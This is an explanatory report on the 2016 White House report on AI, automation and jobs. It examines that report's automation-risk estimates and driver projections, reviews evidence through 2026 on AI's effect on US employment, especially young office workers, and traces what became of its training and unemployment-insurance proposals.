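# AI, automation and US jobs: the 2016 White House report and the debate since

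## What did the 2016 White House report predict about AI and jobs?

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) is a US government report on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect American jobs and how the government should respond. The Obama White House published it on 20 December 2016, a month before Donald Trump took office. It followed the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an October survey of AI in general, from self-driving cars to weapons, which left the economics to a separate White House group. The survey's fifteenth recommendation was for a follow-up on automation and the job market by the end of the year. The administration already had little time left, and Darrow (2016), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Some Jobs But Create Others*, remarked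 that it "may be headed for the exits".

Staff from five White House offices responsible for economics, domestic policy, the budget, and science and technology wrote the December report. The numbers came mainly from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House's body of economists, which Jason Furman then chaired. The staff had in mind AI software that learned one kind of task from large amounts of data. Their main example of progress was image recognition, where the best program's error rate on a popular test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

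The Executive Office of the President told policymakers to prepare for five effects:

- AI would add to productivity growth, that is, growth in output per hour of work.
- Employers would want different skills, including more high-level technical ones.
- The impact would vary across industries, wage levels, education levels, types of job and places.
- The job market would churn, as some jobs disappeared and others appeared.
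- Some workers would lose their jobs in the short run, and possibly for longer, depending on policy.

These predictions are cautious, and several would come true through ordinary economic change alone. Shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more. The White House team also allowed for outcomes ranging from no large new effect on the economy to a shock that left many more people needing help and retraining. The team thought that, at a minimum, drivers and cashiers would see their jobs disappear or change. The more specific predictions are about which workers would lose out, and they rest on a theory about technology and skill.

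### How technology changes the demand for workers

A machine that takes over a task can hurt one worker and help another. Long-distance truck drivers spend most of their working day driving, so an employer with self-driving trucks may not need them. Travelling salespeople also drive, but their job is to sell, and they could do other work while the car drove itself. They would become more productive and might earn more. Automation also creates jobs building, repairing and supervising the machines. Cheaper transport lowers prices, so customers buy more and businesses hire more people to serve them. Over long periods, these adjustments can be very large. Almost half of American employees worked in agriculture in 1870. By 2016 fewer than 2 percent did, and the country produced more food than it needed.

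Different technologies have helped different workers. In the 19th century, factories combined machines with less-skilled labor and undercut the artisans who had made whole products by hand. Computers mostly helped more-skilled workers. They replaced filing clerks and switchboard operators, whose tasks followed rules that a programmer could write down, and they made people who analyze, design and solve problems more productive. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, meaning that it raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. The White House team relied on an estimate by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that this change in the mix of tasks accounted for about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

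The team expected AI to continue the pattern over the following decade. That would hurt less educated workers even if total employment held up, because people who lose a job to this kind of change often don't recover fully. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, whose research the team also used, found that a decade or more after losing their jobs, displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less than they had before.

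### Why the estimates ran from 9 to 47 percent

The Executive Office of the President gave a range of 9 to 47 percent for the share of jobs under threat in the next decade or two. The low and high figures come from two studies of nearly the same question, and they differ mostly because the studies used different methods.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O\*NET, a US government-funded database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They then chose nine O\*NET measures of things that machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained an algorithm on the nine measures and the 70 labels, and used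 it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations scoring above 0.7 counted as high risk, and these accounted for 47 percent of US jobs in 2010.

Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the test measured agreement with the researchers' own labels. If they were systematically wrong about what machines could do, the algorithm would have carried the error into the 632 unlabelled occupations. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace, and they put the horizon at an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The White House summarized their work more firmly, saying that 47 percent of jobs were at risk within that period.

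Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to treating all jobs in an occupation as the same, because machines take over tasks and two people with the same job title may do quite different ones. Their study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They assigned the existing occupation scores to the American respondents, estimated how the scores varied with each person's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the results to predict a new score for every worker. With the same 70 percent cut-off, only 9 percent of US workers were at high risk.

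Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, a 98 percent probability of automation, but Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found that only 24 percent of them could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the corresponding figures were 92 percent and 4 percent.

The gap between 47 and 9 percent comes mostly from how the two studies scored jobs, with little disagreement about technology. The second study used the first study's expert judgments but rated individual workers instead of whole occupations. This moved many jobs from the top or bottom of the scale toward the middle, so far fewer passed the 70 percent threshold. Part of that shift is probably statistical, since predictions from a regression vary less than the data behind them. A worker who scores 60 percent isn't counted, though much of that person's work might still change. The 9 percent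 is best read as the share of jobs that machines could take over almost entirely.

Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn pointed out that legal obstacles and costs slow the adoption of new machines, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

### Low-wage workers and the 83 percent figure

Both studies put less educated and lower-paid workers at greater risk. By the OECD estimate, 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. Using Frey and Osborne's occupation scores, the CEA calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour were highly automatable, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying above $40.

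The 2016 report is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. Its text and chart title describe them as shares of jobs, so that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. The chart's axis correctly labels them as median probabilities. The CEA had already published the same three numbers in February 2016, along with its method. It matched each occupation's median hourly wage to its automation score, sorted the occupations into three wage bands and took the median score in each band.

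The 83 percent therefore means that the median occupation in the lowest band had a score of 0.83. At least half of the occupations in that band were above the 0.7 line for high risk, but the true share could have been 55 percent or 95 percent. The scores measure whether a machine could do the work, in the judgment of a group of researchers. They don't measure a worker's chance of losing a job, although the Washington Examiner's *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs* (2016) presented the 83 percent that way in February. The ranking of the three bands is more informative than the percentages, and Furman stressed it when he told reporters that the risk "varies enormously based on what your salary is".

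The White House team saw one reason why technology might also displace highly paid workers. Because they are expensive, companies have an incentive to build technology that lets cheaper workers replace them. Medical imaging software already allowed staff with mid-level training to make some diagnoses that had needed a specialist, and tax software let less-trained preparers do some of the work of certified accountants. The team gave this point one paragraph and still forecast large falls in demand for lower-skilled workers and small ones for higher-skilled workers.

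### The estimate for drivers

The CEA worked out one case in detail, the effect of self-driving vehicles on people who drive for a living. It began with occupations that involve a lot of driving and little responsibility for leading or coordinating other people, then added drivers for ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft. The total was 3.72 million jobs. It then chose a "replacement weight" for each occupation, the share of jobs that the technology would threaten or substantially alter.

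| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Replacement weight | Jobs threatened or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers of heavy trucks, including tractor-trailers | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 0.90–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
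| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.60–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.60–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

For heavy trucks, multiplying 1,678,280 jobs by 0.80 gives the lower figure, and a weight of 1.0 gives the upper figure, which is the whole occupation. Adding up the rows gives the overall range of 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. School-bus drivers get a low weight because they also look after children, which somebody would still have to do on a self-driving bus.

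The estimate of 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs depends on the weights, which the CEA based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. The 2016 report doesn't show how the CEA arrived at any of them, so they are best treated as informed guesses. Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total at either end of the range. Most of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from uncertainty about heavy trucks and delivery vans, which contribute roughly a third of a million jobs each.

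The CEA cautioned that its estimate is a gross count, which leaves out any new jobs that self-driving vehicles might create. It also gave no date, because the changes could take "years or decades" to arrive. The estimate includes drivers who would keep their jobs in a different form. All this makes it hard to test, since no particular year's count of truck drivers could show it to be wrong.

The CEA was more definite about how displacement would affect workers. Truck and delivery drivers earned more than other workers with the same education, and without help to learn new skills, those who lost their jobs might not find others that paid as well. Their search for work could also push down wages in occupations unrelated to driving.

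### What people would still do better than machines

The White House team also listed social and general intelligence, creativity and human judgment as abilities that AI lacked, and added manual dexterity because robots were still clumsy. The list closely resembles Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. It led to some counterintuitive predictions. Driving and housecleaning both require little formal education, but the team expected automation to reach drivers first, because driving to a given destination under known traffic rules is a better-defined task than "clean the house".

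The CEA expected AI to create jobs directly in four areas. Some people would work alongside AI, as when a health worker explains a computer-assisted diagnosis to a patient. Others would develop AI, work that includes collecting data and might eventually involve philosophers and sociologists. A third group would supervise, license and repair AI systems. A fourth would respond to the wider changes AI caused, for example by redesigning streets for self-driving cars. The CEA gave no numbers for any of these areas and called predicting future job growth "extremely difficult".

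The 2016 report's whole forecast depended on a judgment, stated in its opening letter, that machines were "unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years. Two months earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had called this "very unlikely" in a document signed by two of the same people. The Council also agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that such systems were at least decades away. But in one survey it cited, half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

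The White House team described the alternative in a two-page box headed "The End of Work?". Earlier machines had replaced muscle or sped up calculation, and people had moved to work that needed intelligence. If AI could supply the intelligence as well, the question might become whether technology would help many workers at all, rather than which ones. The box mentions that AI was already improving at translation, basic writing and music composition, which is slightly at odds with the report's confidence about creativity elsewhere.

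It also raises the possibility of "superstar-biased" technological change, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in which the gains go to a much smaller group than educated workers as a whole. In the extreme case, production would need little human labor, and society would have to distribute its output by some means other than wages. The team called this scenario speculative and said they included it to encourage discussion. They ended the box with the possibility that AI would create new products and jobs, as earlier technologies had, and leave most people employed.

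### Why the outcome would depend on policy

The White House team did not think technology alone would determine AI's effects on workers. Their main evidence was a comparison with other rich countries, which had adopted similar technology over the previous four decades with different results. Income inequality had risen more in the United States than in other major advanced economies. The share of men in their prime working years who had a job or were looking for one had fallen in almost all rich countries, but more steeply in the United States than in nearly any other.

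The team reasoned that if technology could not explain these differences, then policies and institutions probably did, including minimum wages, collective bargaining and access to education. They gave most attention to active labor-market policy, which is public spending that helps people into work, such as training and job-search assistance. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its GDP on it in 2014, less than half the share it had spent 30 years before. Other OECD countries spent 0.6 percent on average in 2014.

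This evidence is suggestive at best. The United States had both low spending and poor outcomes, but the countries differ in many other ways, and the team did not try to separate the causes. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found that 9 percent of US jobs were highly automatable, the same as the average across the 21 countries they studied. This fits the argument, because it suggests that American jobs were not unusually easy to automate. But their measure is of what machines might do in future, so it cannot explain the previous 40 years. The team proposed three broad strategies for dealing with the five effects it expected from AI: investing in AI, educating and training people, and supporting workers, including those who had to change jobs.

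## Has AI reduced employment in the United States so far?

By late 2026, AI had probably not reduced total US employment by much. The clearest sign of an effect is that employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs whose tasks AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate made the job market look better than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because the labor force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 178,000. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year. That decline includes both people who gave up looking for work and people who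 retired, so it is weak evidence about AI either way.

### Why attention moved from drivers to office workers

The White House team had expected automation to affect mainly low-paid workers, and it studied drivers most closely. *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Department of Commerce paper, counted 3.8 million people who drove for a living in 2015, close to the CEA's total. It also counted 11.7 million who drove as part of another job, such as repairers and home care aides. Together the two groups made up about one in nine workers. The department thought the larger group might well benefit, since self-driving vehicles could make them more productive.

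After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists turned to generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. They usually start by measuring each occupation's exposure, meaning the extent to which AI could do its tasks or people are using AI for them. One common measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, rates how susceptible each task is to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It takes the tasks from O\*NET, a database that Frey and Osborne also used.

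The resulting list is very different from the one in the 2016 report. Software developers rank near the top, while cleaners and manual laborers rank near the bottom. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, no more than 35 percent of workers have a college degree. In 2016, by contrast, the CEA gave jobs paying under $20 an hour by far the highest automation scores. Some office jobs, including bookkeeping, rank high on both lists.

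In 2024 the CEA estimated that 20 percent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to AI, according to Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*. Half of these, or 10 percent of all workers, were in jobs with relatively low performance requirements, which the CEA thought made the workers easier to replace. College graduates and people with only a high school diploma were about equally exposed, but the graduates' jobs tended to demand more. The CEA therefore still suspected, as it had in 2016, that AI would favor educated workers, though it warned against reading too much into the numbers.

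### What payroll records show about young workers

The most detailed evidence on what has happened since comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each had changed since ChatGPT's release.

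They found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths rose about 10 percent. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors describe employment in the exposed group as 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, since for every 100 jobs in November 2022 there were about 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other. Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

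Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely explanation. The gap for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened. It barely affects total employment because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

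The employment decline comes mainly from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to quit or be laid off, and their departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, but hiring rates in the two groups diverged. The 2016 report dealt with a different harm, drawing on research about people who lose established jobs and then earn less for years. Counts of displaced workers leave out people who were never hired. There has been little effect on pay, although the ADP data cover only base pay, excluding bonuses and company shares.

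Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also examined whether employment growth varied with how people use AI. They used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on whether users hand a task over to Claude or use it to help them do the task themselves. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and about 1 point lower for those over 40. Using Claude for help was not associated with lower employment growth. The economists consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs.

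One proposed explanation for slower growth in entry-level jobs is that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through practice. The data fit this explanation, but the link between written-down knowledge and slower growth in entry-level jobs is no longer statistically significant after accounting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

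### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. To test other explanations, they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018 and adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
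|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

The gap barely changes when the economists adjust for interest rates, an obvious alternative explanation because they began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so it isn't only an after-effect of the technology industry's hiring boom.

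Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero. The payroll data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

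Education probably doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in occupations where few people have degrees. In those occupations, the gap extended to workers up to age 30, so experience may give less protection to people without degrees. That would partly fit the White House team's view that less educated workers were more vulnerable.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI alone, because the most exposed occupations began losing ground to the least exposed after mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their position in 2018 and 2019. A simple return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when they were back at that position, but the decline continued for more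 than three years.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024 it was only 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference. But ADP's clients are also larger than the typical firm, and their employees are more often in exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

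Government employment records offer some support for the payroll study. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compared industries state by state, using records that link workers to their employers. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. As in the ADP study, this was mainly because employers hired fewer people. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, which is surprisingly fast for an effect of AI, since few businesses can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months.

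### The case for remote work

The Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT was released, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. He told NPR for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that beginners need training, which is harder to provide remotely, and that employers who hire remotely can choose among experienced people across the country. NPR also described a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found remote work explained more of the rise in young graduates' unemployment than AI did.

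Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Using online professional profiles and job postings, two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and the link remained. They also found that exposed young workers fell behind in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work alone can't easily explain.

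Another objection is that the companies using AI most are not the ones cutting back. Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce research company, studied more than 21,000 US firms. At those spending most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum cited this result to NPR as evidence that AI isn't replacing beginners. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that is doing well can afford both new software and new staff, and may be taking business from competitors who then hire less. In the ADP data, by contrast, employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most.

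### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, more new graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in school, focusing on June, July and August, when many new graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

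The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

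These results and the payroll study's can both be right, because they measure different things. If employers in exposed occupations hire 100 fewer graduates, and 60 of those graduates find other work and 20 go back to school, employment in the exposed occupations is down by 100, but unemployment is up by only 20. Something like this seems to have happened at ADP's clients, where growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses and total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. Both studies count a graduate as employed even if she wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop.

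Fairlie and Wu's method could also miss some changes. Three of the four earlier summers they used for comparison came after ChatGPT's release, so an effect that had built up gradually since 2023 would already be partly in their baseline. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so sampling error could hide a moderate increase. Their result is good evidence against a sudden jump in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a slow deterioration.

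Two other studies suggest that any effect on overall unemployment is small. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compared unemployment across the whole workforce and found that since 2022 it had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed.

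### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger number from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. These researchers estimated that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which matches the payroll study.

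The 1.5 million shortfall reflects everything that has pushed white-collar employment below its old trend, and AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also name higher interest rates and a pullback after very heavy hiring during the pandemic, so the study is stronger evidence that white-collar hiring is weak than that AI is the reason. More than half of the shortfall is expected growth that didn't happen, so the figure depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

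Counts of layoffs have the opposite problem, because they include only cuts that a company publicly blames on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these from May 2023 to October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, which is tiny compared with the normal turnover of US jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which the payroll evidence suggests are the main ways AI would reduce employment. It could also be too high if, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says in a remark quoted by Fairlie and Wu, AI is a convenient excuse for cuts that companies wanted to make anyway.

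The number of announced job cuts blamed on AI also swings sharply from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 that October. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the numbers must partly reflect a few large announcements and how companies choose to explain their cuts.

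Goldman's model, which is meant to capture more than announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Its economists see the effect mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They also estimate that construction employment tied to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Much of this construction work will end when the buildings are finished, and the CEA did not have this kind of job in mind when it listed the work that AI would create.

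### How far AI has spread through the economy

US spending on AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Lichtenberg judged that AI so far looks "more like a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution". The White House team had expected faster productivity growth to be one of AI's main benefits.

The effects may be modest partly because most workplaces still don't use AI. In the latest Census Bureau survey figures that Goldman cites, 25.0 percent of businesses use it. The share is more than 60 percent in computing and publishing, but growth in use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 might be the first year when workplace use was widespread enough to have a visible effect on new graduates.

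AI has also improved considerably over the period the employment figures cover. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite a software engineering test on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of work tasks. Employment trends since 2022 therefore combine the effects of weak early chatbots with those of much more capable systems, which many businesses have only just started to use. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

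## What did the report propose, and what became of it?

Little of the White House team's program for workers became law. Federal training funds have not kept up with inflation, 16 states pay unemployment benefits for less time than the team recommended, and the main federal wage insurance program has been closed to newly displaced workers since 2022.

### The three strategies

The first strategy was to invest in AI. The Executive Office of the President argued for more federal research funding, the use of AI against cyberattacks and fraud, and a larger and more diverse AI workforce, but attached no budget to the strategy. It also warned that a company holding most of a market's customer data might use AI to shut out new rivals. Investment in AI has since soared, though companies have supplied most of the money.

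The education strategy began with preschool, because the United States ranked 28th of 38 OECD countries for enrolling four-year-olds. It also included computer science classes for all schoolchildren, more apprenticeships, and two years of free community college, which could benefit 9 million students if every state took part. The third strategy was to give workers more support and bargaining power. It covered unemployment benefits, wages, unions and taxes, and called for cheaper housing and simpler occupational licensing so that people could move to places with more jobs.

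Most of the report's proposals were already on Obama's agenda. The report presented its plans for community college, unemployment insurance, wage insurance and capital taxes as ones he had already proposed, so a skeptic could say that AI had merely given the administration a new argument for old policies. The report argued that most of its strategies "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation" and would matter more if AI changed the economy a lot.

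That is a reasonable answer when estimates of the jobs at risk run from 9 to 47 percent, because a policy that is worthwhile anyway doesn't depend on the forecast. But it left the team with little to offer if the high estimates proved right. They wrote that unemployment insurance might then need a significant upgrade, and that policymakers might explore job creation programs and a stronger safety net, but they didn't say what any of this would look like or cost.

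### Job training

The government spent about $3 billion a year under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job-training law, and trained about 175,000 people. The team calculated that spending the same share of GDP as Germany would take $18 billion. At $6,000 a person, the extra $15 billion would train another 2.5 million people a year.

Under this plan, funding would rise sixfold but the number of trainees would rise about fifteenfold, because the team assumed that all the new money would go to training, whereas the existing money also pays for services such as job-search help. The number of trainees also depends heavily on the cost of training each person. The Century Foundation's *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance* put the average at $13,623 per participant in a separate program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. At that price, $15 billion would train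 about 1.1 million people.

The increase never came. The Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026) lists $948 million for young people, $876 million for adults and $1.396 billion for dislocated workers (mainly people who have been laid off). The $3.22 billion total is about 7 percent more than in 2016, but prices have risen much more. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have replaced the separate programs with a single grant of $2.97 billion, according to the National Skills Coalition, an advocacy group. Congress kept the programs separate, and formula funding fell by only about $10 million, according to NAWB, which represents local workforce boards.

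*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether more training money would help people whose jobs are exposed to AI. The economists studied people who trained under the act and its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person, from an occupation with similar AI exposure, who had received only job-search help, and compared the two people's earnings in the three quarters before and after the program. The records covered 1.67 million periods of training, but the economists could use only about 108,000, mainly because local offices often hadn't recorded people's occupations.

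Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter relative to their matches, roughly 15 percent of what the average person in the study had earned before. The most common jobs in this group were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, one of the economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Trainees who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a later version of the paper, with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attributed this mainly to people moving into less exposed work.

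If a gain of $1,470 a quarter lasted, it would cover a $6,000 course in about a year. But the 2025 version included only people who had earnings in all six quarters, so it left out trainees who failed to find a job. Caseworkers also decide who gets training, and they may favor people who would have done well anyway. The gains were largest when employers were short of workers, and a wave of AI job losses would create the opposite conditions. Economists disagree on this point, though, because an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that programs like these work better in weak job markets.

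A 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It uses 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. Participants' pay often rose, but people tend to seek help after an unusually bad spell, so some of that increase would probably have happened without the program.

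The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different people. Only a small share of people who use these services get occupational training, so most of the 23 million records are probably for people who got only lighter help, such as job-search advice. The first study also deals with the recovery problem better, because its matched comparison group had looked for help too. The first study is therefore the better guide to what training does, while the DeepMind paper is a useful warning about what the system as a whole achieves.

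These programs also don't match the problem that has appeared so far. In the data Hyman and colleagues used, 57 percent of trainees were in the program that gives priority to low-income and disadvantaged adults, and 35 percent were in the one for laid-off workers. Neither program is aimed at new graduates whom employers in exposed occupations are no longer hiring.

### Unemployment insurance

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance and decides how much to pay and for how long. By 2016 fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received benefits. The White House team wanted every state to pay for up to 26 weeks, the traditional maximum, because people might need longer to retrain or change occupation. States with high unemployment or rapid job losses would pay for as many as 52 more weeks, or 78 in all. The team also wanted states to build up their reserves, since fewer than 20 had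 enough to last one year of recession.

In late 2026, 16 states pay unemployment benefits for fewer than 26 weeks, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee pay for no more than 12. CBPP counted 13 states below 26 weeks in April 2024. Part of the increase may be automatic, because most of the 16 states shorten the maximum when unemployment is low.

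Michigan, by contrast, raised its maximum duration of unemployment benefits from 20 weeks to 26 under a law signed in December 2024, according to Michigan UIA's *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026). The state also expanded work sharing, another of the White House team's ideas, in which an employer cuts hours instead of jobs and the state pays partial benefits. Since July 2026, employers have been able to cut hours by 10 to 60 percent, compared with 15 to 45 percent before.

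The amounts vary as much as the durations. The Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026) lists maximum weekly benefits, before any allowance for dependents, from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state.

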